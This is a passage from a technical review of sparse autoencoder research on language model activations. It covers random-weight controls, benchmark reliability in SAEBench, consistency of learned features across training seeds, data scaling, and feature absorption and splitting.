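of all the times that any feature is present. For $q = 0.08$ the share is 55%, and for $q = 0.43$ it is 98.6%. If TopK recovered the commonest 43%, it missed more than half of the features but only about 1% of their occurrences. Someone who wants to explain typical activations might accept that. Someone searching for a rare and dangerous concept could not.

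The artificial activations may also have been unusually hard to decompose. With 20 features of strength 1 active in 100 dimensions, interference alone typically produces a projection of about $\sqrt{20/100} \approx 0.45$ onto the direction of an inactive feature. About 40 of the 3,180 inactive features would have projections above 1, the strength of an active feature. With 160 active features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the typical projection would be 0.26, and only about five of more than 73,000 inactive features would exceed 1. This calculation assumes that features point in random directions, which real ones may not.

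Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic data would be even harder, because real features tend to occur together. They repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, a larger artificial dataset in which some features are correlated and others can be active only when a more general feature is active. The table gives the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest latent.

| SAE type | Explained variance, L0 of 20 | Similarity | Explained variance, L0 of 100 | Similarity |
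|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

TopK again recovered the features best. The TopK SAE with an L0 of 20 and the BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 100 explained almost the same share of the variance (0.897 and 0.891), but TopK's latents were much closer to the true features (0.644 versus 0.489). Explained variance therefore can't show which of two SAEs has found the right features, even when the data do consist of sparse features.

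### SAEs with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with SAEs that they had prevented from learning properly. They used three controls:

- With a frozen decoder, every latent keeps the random direction it starts with. Training adjusts only the encoder, which decides when the latent is active.
- With a frozen encoder, every latent detects a random direction. Training adjusts its threshold and what it writes.
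- With a soft-frozen decoder, each latent's direction can move during training, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point can't fall below 0.8. The encoder is free to learn.

The paper's summary compares trained SAEs with the controls on autointerp (0.90 against 0.87), probing (0.72 against 0.69) and RAVEL editing (0.72 against 0.73). The controls' probing score comes from the fully frozen decoder, but their editing score comes from the soft-frozen one. On autointerp, the soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE scored 0.88. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of 160.

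| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No control matches the trained SAE in every column. The soft-frozen SAE edits as well as the trained one but is clearly worse at probing. The frozen decoder nearly matches the trained SAE at probing with one latent but edits badly. Its RAVEL score of 0.554 is barely above the roughly 0.5 that an edit with no effect would get.

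The claim that editing works without learned directions therefore depends on the soft-frozen control, and that control can learn a good deal. Let $r$ be a latent's random starting direction and $f$ the direction of a real feature. In 2,304 dimensions, the two are almost certain to be nearly perpendicular. The limit of 0.8 still lets the latent move to

$$w = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

which has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the feature. Without any movement, even the best of 73,728 random directions would typically reach only about 0.09.

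Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within the permitted range of any latent is less than 1 in $10^{315}$. That rules out a latent that closely matches the feature, but one could still have moved most of the way towards it, which might be enough for editing.

Their own test of stricter limits suggests that the movement matters. When the directions were drawn evenly from the whole space and held fixed, the RAVEL score was 0.562. Letting them turn by up to 18 degrees (a limit of 0.95) raised it to 0.681. A limit of 0.9 gave 0.712 and a limit of 0.8 gave 0.728, so most of the improvement came from the first 18 degrees. The researchers instead stress how little the score drops as the limit tightens from 0.8 to 0.95, but the directions could still move in all three of those SAEs.

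They chose the soft-frozen control because, in ordinary training, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its decoder directions had hardly moved. They suspect that SAEs get much of their performance by selecting well among nearly random directions, but do not claim to have confirmed this.

Probing and autointerp need a different control because both depend on when latents are active, which the encoder determines, and neither uses the decoder directions. An SAE with a frozen decoder still has a trained encoder, so its good probing score doesn't show that random latents can detect concepts. The researchers also drew its "random" directions to match the overall shape of Gemma's activations, so the directions contained some information about the model. With directions drawn evenly from the whole space, the one-latent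 probing score fell from 0.692 to 0.669.

The frozen encoder is the fairer comparison for these two measures, and it did worse. It scored 0.638 on one-latent probing, and only about 30% of its latents had an autointerp score above 0.7. Still, 0.638 is well above chance for untrained detectors. The size of the dictionary probably explains much of this, because the code picks the best of 73,728 latents for each property, and some will fit reasonably well by accident.

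The controls also usually scored significantly lower than the trained SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons for each measure, covering two SAE designs, two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B. Trained SAEs scored significantly higher in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 for one-latent probing accuracy and 20 for RAVEL. Each comparison had only three seeds per side, so the non-significant results are weak evidence that the trained SAEs and controls were equal.

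At layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama, RAVEL could hardly distinguish good SAEs from bad ones. Trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 there, and one Llama control still scored 0.485 despite explaining none of the variance and performing exactly at chance in probing. Similar scores at these two sites are therefore weak evidence about whether SAEs learn real features.

The paper's general point holds despite these problems. A probing accuracy of 0.72 is less impressive when random detectors reach 0.64. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a verdict against SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train all three controls on the same data, with several seeds where possible, and report the gap on each measure separately. For editing, the fully frozen decoder is a more informative control than the soft-frozen one, because a small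 gap between an SAE and the soft-frozen control may only mean that both learned something.

### SAEs trained on random language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model rather than the SAE. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A model with random weights has learned nothing, so a high score for its SAE can't mean that the SAE found something the model learned.

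They used three kinds of random model. One was Pythia's saved checkpoint from before training. For the other two, they replaced the trained model's weights with random numbers that matched the mean and variance of each weight matrix. One of these also randomized the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the network), and the other kept the trained embeddings. They also included a control that should fail, in which they fed the trained model a new random vector for every token in the text, so even repeated words got different vectors.

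Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 latents from each SAE. It then read passages with some tokens marked and used the label to judge whether the marked tokens activate the latent. Heap and colleagues summarise the results with a measure that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement.

For the 6.9B model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control with inconsistent tokens was near chance. Reconstruction scores were often similar too. The gap between the two versions was wider for the smallest Pythia model, which fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that interpretability scores clearly separated their one-layer transformer from a randomised copy.

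The likely reason is that many latents respond to a single token. In one of the random models, a latent in layer 20 was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Other latents in random models responded to "tasks", "small" or "papers". A random network still gives each token its own consistent vector, and an SAE can learn to detect that vector several layers later. Such latents are easy to label, but they only indicate which words appear in the text.

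To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activity is spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$, the spread is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

A latent active only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on four different tokens has an entropy of $\ln 4$, about 1.39. In trained models, the entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise. Only the trained models had accurately labeled latents that were active on many different tokens.

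The measure separates trained from random models where the average score fails to, and it takes little compute. But the researchers call it preliminary, and a wide spread does not necessarily mean that a latent has an abstract meaning. A replication could report autointerp scores separately for latents with low and high entropy.

Heap and colleagues also considered why the activations of a random network would suit an SAE at all. Suppose the input is a sum of a few features, $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where the columns of $D$ are the feature directions, $z$ is mostly zeros and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

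$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

A random layer can pass on sparse structure that was already in the text, because its output is a sum of the same few features with new directions. In experiments with toy data, random networks also seemed to make their inputs sparser. The researchers did not determine which effect matters more in random transformers.

The result is unlikely to be an accident of one setting. It held for two of the models when the researchers increased the SAEs' training data from 100 million to 1 billion tokens, and for Pythia-160M when they varied the width and sparsity. On Pythia-1B, SAEs with very few latents, of which only four were active at a time, reconstructed activations much worse than standard SAEs but got similar autointerp scores, which casts further doubt on the score itself. However, all the experiments used Pythia models, and one model wrote and tested all the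 labels.

The paper first circulated under the title *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and some readers took it as evidence against SAEs in general. According to a commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Samuel Marks and other interpretability researchers replied that the results were valid but partly explained by the labelling procedure. The paper's later title and text are consistent with that reading. Heap and colleagues now say that SAEs may capture more in trained models than in random ones without this appearing in the average scores. They also cite an earlier study of chess-playing models in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. That study could check latents against the state of the board, which is a more direct test than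 asking a language model to guess from a label.

### An audit of SAEBench

Even if a high score proves little, researchers could still use the measures to choose the better of two SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined whether the measures can do this and found that two of them should not be used at all. Chanin helped create both SAEBench and SynthSAEBench, so the paper partly criticizes the author's own work.

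The simplest check was to evaluate the same SAE five times with different seeds. Here the seed affects only the evaluation, for example which latents or texts it samples, and the SAE never changes. If the scores have a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two SAEs' scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s$. Because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, Chanin requires a difference of at least

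$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2}\,s \approx 3.93\,s$$

before treating it as more than noise at the usual 95% level.

Chanin then trained four quite different SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, and scored them repeatedly during training. A useful measure should separate the four SAEs, and their scores should not get worse as they train. In the table, the signal-to-noise ratio is the spread between the SAEs' average scores divided by the fluctuation between checkpoints of the same SAE. The smallest reliable difference comes from a Gemma Scope SAE with 65K latents.

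| Measure | Smallest reliable difference | Signal-to-noise ratio | During training |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.008 | 5.4 to 6.6 | Rises |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.035 | 4.2 | Rises |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.004 | 2.6 | Rises |
| Autointerp | 0.016 | 1.8 | Rises |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.031 | 3.5 to 3.9 | Falls for two of the four SAEs |
| SCR, 500 latents deleted | 0.086 | 1.5 | Falls for all four |
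| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.083 | 3.0 to 3.9 | Falls for all four |

For comparison, the signal-to-noise ratio of the plain reconstruction error was 14.2.

These thresholds also affect how to read the random controls. Korznikov and colleagues ran autointerp once per SAE, on 200 latents, whereas Chanin's threshold of 0.016 is for 1,000 latents. If the noise shrinks with the square root of the number of latents, the threshold for 200 is about 0.036. The gap between 0.90 and 0.87 is smaller than that, so it could be entirely noise, but the true gap could also be twice as large. The autointerp result therefore can't establish that the control matched the trained SAE.

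RAVEL's disentanglement score, the average of its cause and isolation scores, is less noisy than either one, which is a reason not to rely on either alone. The cause and isolation scores each had a standard deviation of nearly 0.02, but their average had a standard deviation of only 0.001. Their errors must therefore largely cancel, presumably because an edit that changes more facts raises the cause score and lowers the isolation score.

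SCR and TPP have a more basic fault because an SAE's score can fall with more training. With 10 latents deleted, which Chanin treats as the standard setting for both metrics, TPP rose during training for all four SAEs, but it fell for all four with 50 or more deleted. This may be because a better SAE concentrates each concept in fewer latents, so deleting hundreds removes mostly unrelated ones. A researcher could reverse the ranking of two SAEs by changing $N$, the number of latents deleted.

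The four SAEs in this comparison were deliberately different. Researchers more often compare small variations on one design, so Chanin also trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs, with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores separated these variants more clearly than chance would. Four of the seven measured reconstruction, and the other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL disentanglement. On several of the remaining scores, including one-latent sparse probing, a different variant scored best with each of the three seeds. If a paper trains each variant only once, the best result may therefore be due to the seed.

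A consistent measure can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also used SynthSAEBench, a dataset with 16,384 known features. Of these, 10,880 form 128 family trees. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, and features with the same parent are never active together. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the dataset, covering five designs and seven levels of L0. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, so it could represent at most a quarter of the features, and Chanin assumed it would learn roughly the most common ones.

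For each SAE, Chanin calculated how closely its decoder directions matched the true features, then checked whether the benchmarks ranked the SAEs in the same order as this measure did. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

| Measure | Fewest latents used | Rank correlation | Most latents used | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing for one feature | 1 | +0.70 | 16 | +0.49 |
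| Probing for a combination of features | 1 | +0.48 | 16 | +0.87 |
| SCR | 10 | +0.65 | 500 | −0.64 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | 500 | +0.60 |

In a combination task, the classifier might have to detect whether two particular features are both active. All the features in the table are among the 4,096 most common.

Probing did reasonably well, but it became uninformative for good SAEs. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, although the match between latents and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP scores at the standard setting were unrelated to SAE quality. Chanin found that 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher on SCR at its standard setting than a perfect SAE built from the true features, although SCR had seemed acceptable before that test. On variants of the dataset, SCR's correlation with quality ranged from +0.90 to −0.10,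 but each figure comes from only five trained SAEs and may be partly due to chance.

On real activations, Chanin tested two damaged versions of a Gemma Scope SAE with 16K latents. One had its decoder directions shuffled, so each latent wrote another latent's direction. The other had random weights and a threshold that gave it the same L0 as the original. Chanin used reduced versions of several of the tests to save computation, so the scores are comparable only with each other.

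| SAE | Sparse probing | sae-probes | Autointerp | RAVEL | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.208 | 0.046 |
| Decoder shuffled | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.290 | −0.002 | 0.004 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.694 | 0.291 | −0.002 | 0.002 |

The original SAE beat the random one on all six measures. Unlike this random SAE, Korznikov and colleagues' controls each had one part that could learn, which may explain why their results seem to conflict with this one. The comparison suggests that partial training accounts for a good part of their controls' success. Even without training, the random SAE covered about two thirds of the distance from chance (0.5) to the original's score on sparse probing.

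Shuffling the decoder did not change the probing, sae-probes or autointerp scores, which confirms that these scores depend only on when latents are active. An SAE could score well on all three and still be useless for steering. RAVEL, SCR and TPP detected the damage, so SCR and TPP can detect a badly broken SAE even though they can't rank working ones.

Chanin considers sae-probes the most reliable measure in the suite, and attributes this to its 113 datasets and carefully tuned classifiers. Its datasets are natural text and can't be used with artificial activations, so the evidence for it comes from the tests of noise and training. It is also poor at separating variants of the same design. It doesn't use the decoder, so anyone who wants to steer with an SAE should report RAVEL disentanglement as well. A high score is not evidence that SAEs detect concepts better than an ordinary classifier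 trained directly on the activations.

The training comparisons all used one layer of Gemma 2 2B. The reseeding tests also covered SAEs for GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B, where the pattern of noise was similar.

### Neurons as a control

A random control gives the score an SAE can reach without learning anything about the model. The model's own neurons are a more demanding control, because training has shaped them and using them requires no SAE. In blinded ratings by Bricken and colleagues, latents scored much higher than neurons, but they studied a one-layer transformer, and neurons in a large modern model might be easier to interpret.

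Any estimate of how many neurons are interpretable depends on the unit counted and the standard for calling it interpretable. A researcher can count a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, or poles. If a neuron were positive on French text and negative on legal text, it would have two unrelated meanings, but each pole would have only one. Requiring one main meaning is also a looser standard than requiring a single meaning, because it allows minor ones. So if a study found that most neuron poles in a large model had one main meaning, the result would not be directly comparable with lower figures for whole neurons, and it would not show that neurons become clearer as models grow.

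It also would not show that neurons are as interpretable as latents. To show that, someone would have to label neuron poles and latents from the same model with the same procedure, and test both sets of labels on weak as well as strong activations. Qwen-Scope includes SAEs for Qwen3 8B, for instance, so outsiders could run the comparison on that model without training their own.

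## Whether a second training run finds the same features

Every SAE starts from random weights, so two training runs on the same activations can produce different dictionaries. If latents correspond to features that the language model uses, a second run should find mostly the same ones. Researchers test this by training SAEs that differ only in their random seed, then counting how many latents in one have a counterpart in the other.

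### Matching two dictionaries

Latents have no fixed order, so a latent's number gives no clue to its counterpart in another SAE. Researchers compare directions instead, usually by cosine similarity. Suppose SAE A and SAE B have three latents each, with these similarities between their decoder directions:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
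| A3 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The simplest rule pairs each latent in A with the most similar latent in B. A1 and A2 would then both get B1, and B2 would have no partner. The Hungarian algorithm avoids this by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Here it pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.10. The next best pairing has a total of 1.50.

The researcher then has to decide how similar the two latents in a pair must be to count as the same. All three pairs pass a threshold of 0.3, two pass 0.7 and one passes 0.8. The two SAEs therefore share 100%, 67% or 33% of their latents, depending on the threshold.

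Most researchers count two features as the same if their directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two directions with a similarity of 0.7 are still about 46 degrees apart, and one accounts for only about half of the other's squared length. But a similarity that high is very unlikely to arise by chance. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3 8B, the best match for a random direction among 131,000 others would typically have a similarity of about 0.07.

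### The 30% result

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained TopK SAEs with different seeds on the same text in the same order. They matched latents between SAEs by encoder direction and, separately, by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared only if both matchings gave it the same counterpart, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this standard, two SAEs with 32,768 latents for an MLP in Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents for an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

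Most of the remaining latents were far from matching. In Pythia, the average similarity was 0.72 for latents whose encoder and decoder matchings agreed and 0.33 for the others. Training more SAEs reduced the unmatched share only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE still had no counterpart in the other eight.

Some of the unmatched latents had good labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had an autointerp score of 0.865. The closest available partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and a vague label about characters inside longer words. So a latent with a good label may not appear in a second run, and any single SAE probably misses some interpretable latents.

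The share of matched latents fell as the dictionaries got wider and as TopK kept more latents active, and it rose with longer training. SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty matched better than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. The GPT-2 SAEs in earlier studies were narrower and used ReLU, which helps explain why those studies found that SAEs with different seeds shared more than 90% of their latents.

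Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reported a much more encouraging figure for TopK, a score of 0.80 on language-model activations. Their paper, *Position*, argues that interpretability researchers should prioritize consistency between runs. Their score is an average over matched pairs rather than the share of pairs above a threshold. In the three-latent example, the average is 0.70, although only one pair in three passes a threshold of 0.8. The two results therefore don't contradict each other, but each gives a very different impression when read alone.

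### What the unmatched latents do

Counting matches gives every latent equal weight. To test whether the unmatched ones matter, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable, and the average latent reappeared in about three quarters of the runs. These percentages are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's because this standard ignores the encoder and is therefore looser.

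The researchers then deleted latents from the reconstruction. Unstable latents are active on fewer tokens (0.18% on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones), so they deleted four unstable latents for every stable one, which meant the deleted unstable latents were active more often in total. Even so, removing them hardly changed the explained variance and made the model's predictions only modestly worse, while removing the stable latents did much more damage.

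The two groups also had different kinds of labels. Labels for unstable latents typically described spelling, such as 'the substring "wr" at the start of words'. Stable latents had labels such as reflexive pronouns, the phrase "no longer", or words related to peace and calmness. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. GPT-5 could tell the groups apart from the labels alone 88% of the time.

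An unstable latent need not be noise, because two dictionaries can cover the same part of activation space with different directions. Suppose one run finds the directions $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and another finds

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}\right), \quad \left(-\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right), \quad \left(\tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right)$$

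The highest similarity between any two directions from different runs is 0.67, so none count as shared at a threshold of 0.7, even though both sets span the same three-dimensional space.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs in GPT-2 that unstable latents, which don't reliably reappear when an SAE is retrained, occupy a similar space in different SAEs. The space spanned by one SAE's unstable latents fitted those of a second SAE almost as well as the second SAE's own space did. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE also worked about equally well on others. The researchers then built artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the latents for the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

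However, the shared space in GPT-2 is much larger than a plane. Its effective dimension is 59% to 65% of the activation's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable latents. Even a random direction would lie mostly inside a space that large, so the overlap alone is modest evidence. The classifier result is stronger evidence because it shows that unstable latents have recognisable directions. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable latent arises in this way.

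Paulo and Belrose's result could mean that most of an SAE's features are arbitrary results of its starting weights, or that every run finds a common core and divides up the rest differently. The GPT-2 experiments support the second reading. The question remains open for Llama 3 8B, since Gerasimov and colleagues' largest model had about 2 billion parameters and their widest SAEs had half as many latents. Under either reading, one dictionary shouldn't be treated as the definitive list of a model's features.

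When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, almost no latents were stable across seeds, although many still had accurate labels. Checking whether latents reappear across seeds could therefore help distinguish trained models from random ones, since Heap and colleagues found that autointerp scores barely separate the two.

Longer training did not remove the instability. The unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens. The type of SAE made a larger difference:

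| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 72% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity. Ranking SAE types by stability gives almost exactly the reverse of ranking them by explained variance, so a team that chooses a type by reconstruction alone will tend to choose a less reproducible one.

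Stability also depends on the model and the width, so a figure from one model is a poor guide to another. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, only 1% to 2% of latents were unstable at every width tested, though the stable share fell from 56% with 16,384 latents to 48% with 65,536. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, the same change in width raised the unstable share from 6% to 47%.

### How much data a matching dictionary needs

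SAEs from different groups can differ in the amount of training data as well as the seed. A university group may have much less data than Google. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the activations from a stream of 500 million tokens and compared each one with a reference SAE trained on the whole stream.

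Reconstruction needed little data. For one BatchTopK SAE on Qwen3 8B, the share of the model's predictive performance that survived splicing was 98.4% with 5 million tokens and 98.9% with 500 million. This is a lenient measure, since its baseline is a model with the activation wiped, but the other SAEBench scores did not improve steadily with data either. Matching the latents of the reference took far more:

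| SAE | Tokens | Encoder and decoder give the same counterpart | Similarity also above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| | 50 million | 83% | 29% |
| Qwen3 8B, BatchTopK | 5 million | 66% | 1% |
| | 25 million | 81% | 9% |
| | 50 million | 85% | 18% |

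Agreeing on a counterpart is a weak standard, so the third column is less reassuring than it looks. In one Gemma pair where both matchings agreed, the label for the small run's latent was about cancer and medical research, while its counterpart's was about mathematical expressions and code. The share of latents that match also depends on the threshold. With 50 million tokens, the Qwen SAE shared 18% of its latents with the reference at 0.7, 49% at 0.5, and 73% at 0.3.

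These results can't be compared with the 30% for Llama, because Ghosh and colleagues did not set out to vary the seed. In two of their three example pairs, the matched latents have the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless the two runs started from the same weights. A new seed might well produce fewer matches. They also don't report training a second SAE on all 500 million tokens, so nobody knows how close to 100% the matches could get.

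It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from data. Ghosh and colleagues say they kept the number of training steps fixed, but they also say they used each activation only once, in batches of 2,048. At that batch size, 5 million activations last about 2,400 steps and 500 million last about 244,000. If the smaller runs were that short, their latents may have matched poorly because training ended before the directions had settled.

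Selecting data by choosing activations as far apart as possible gave higher autointerp scores than random selection in 79% of comparisons, but worse reconstruction. This method mostly favoured large activations. In the smallest Gemma sample, the average length of the selected activations was 29% above normal.

Ghosh and colleagues also proved a theorem about when less data should still give the same dictionary. If training keeps a fixed fraction of a growing sample, the resulting SAE and one trained on the full sample eventually have the same encoder and decoder directions, apart from their order. The proof needs four assumptions:

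- **A common objective.** Both runs use the same architecture, preprocessing and loss, and the smaller sample is representative.
- **Statistical consistency.** As the samples grow, the average loss on each sample approaches the average loss on all the text, for every possible setting of the SAE's weights.
- **Successful optimisation.** Training gets ever closer to the lowest loss possible on its sample.
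- **Identifiability.** All SAEs with the lowest possible loss have the same directions, and any clearly different dictionary has a noticeably higher loss.

Let $R(\theta)$ be the average loss on all the text of an SAE with weights $\theta$, and let $R^*$ be its lowest possible value. Let $a$ be the largest gap between the loss on the sample and the loss on all the text, and $\eta$ the amount by which training misses the lowest loss on the sample. The trained SAE, with weights $\hat\theta$, then satisfies

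$$R(\hat\theta) \le R^* + 2a + \eta$$

The second assumption makes $a$ shrink to zero, and the third does the same for $\eta$, so both SAEs end up with nearly the lowest possible loss. Concluding that they also learn nearly the same dictionary requires identifiability.

A researcher can ensure the first assumption by design, and the second is reasonable for large random samples. The third is uncertain because SAE training can settle on solutions that are good but not the best, which Paulo and Belrose blame for the differences between seeds. Identifiability is the most doubtful assumption because it can fail even if training is perfect. In the earlier example of massive activations, TopK had the same reconstruction error whether one latent or two reconstructed the activation. If several dictionaries share the lowest loss, more data can't determine which one training will find. An L1 penalty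 would favour the single latent, which fits the greater stability of ReLU SAEs.

### Splitting and absorption

Latents may not match one to one between SAEs of different widths, because a wider SAE can split one latent into several. Bricken and colleagues saw one latent for base64 text split into three in a wider dictionary. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), David Chanin and colleagues measured such splitting in Gemma Scope SAEs with 16K and 65K latents, using the first letters of words. They trained a classifier to detect words beginning with a given letter using one latent, then two. The second latent made the classifier much more accurate for L, so the SAE had split "starts with L" between at least two latents, but it made little difference for N. Sparser SAEs had more splitting.

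Absorption is harder to notice. A latent seems to detect words that start with L but does not activate on a few of them, such as "lion", because a latent for "lion" also encodes the first letter. Training for sparsity encourages this. Let $\ell$ be the direction for "starts with L" and $m$ the direction for "lion", both of length one and perpendicular to each other. The activation for "lion" is $\ell + m$. Two separate latents reconstruct it with a value of 1 each, for a total of 2 in the L1 penalty. A single latent with the direction $(\ell + m)/\sqrt{2}$ reconstructs it just as well with a value of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. Under TopK, the merged latent leaves room for another active latent.

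An SAE can therefore lower its loss by making the general latent unreliable. This is a problem for anyone who uses a latent as a detector, because its label doesn't indicate which cases it will miss. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs. More training data doesn't seem to prevent absorption. In one of Ghosh and colleagues' BatchTopK SAEs for Qwen3 8B, the absorption score was about 3% with 5 million training tokens and 12% with 500 million.

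Absorption is probably not the main reason that seeds disagree. Letting TopK keep more latents active should reduce absorption, but Paulo and Belrose found that it reduced the share of latents that match across seeds.

### Are there canonical units?

Some researchers had hoped that a wide enough SAE would find the model's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) made this hope precise in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by defining a canonical set of units as one that is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). The seed experiments are evidence against uniqueness, and Leask and colleagues tested completeness and atomicity.

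One study tested completeness by inserting latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, using eight SAEs for GPT-2 small with 768 to 98,304 latents. An inserted latent that improves the reconstruction adds information the smaller SAE was missing, while one that repeats information already covered makes the reconstruction worse because that information is counted twice. About 43% of the latents in the 1,536-latent SAE (657 of them) had no close counterpart in the 768-latent one, and inserting latents of this kind tended to improve the reconstruction. One was active on the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE had unusually large errors on that phrase, so it had missed the information rather than storing it in a broader latent. Error was still falling at the largest width, so none of the eight SAEs seems to have been complete.

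"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether latents are atomic by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to represent each of the first SAE's 49,152 directions. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into latents for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the labels of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

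Sparsity can again explain the result. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, so only one is active at a time. Training for sparsity therefore favours combinations in wider dictionaries, and there may be no width at which the latents represent only the basic parts.

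The case against completeness is stronger than the case against atomic latents. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, leaving much of what distinguishes one latent from another unexplained. A model can also use a direction as a unit even if that direction is a sum of others. The latent for Einstein, for example, may share directions with those for other scientists and still have its own role. The study covered only two models, and none of its dictionaries was as wide as Anthropic's. Its advice to try several widths and keep the one that suits the task applies regardless.

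### Remedies and their gains

The simplest remedy is to penalise the SAE's weights. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) penalised the squared weights of TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. Among latents still in use, the share that matched across seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. The success rate of steering, as judged by GPT-5.1, also rose from 6.3% to 13.0%.

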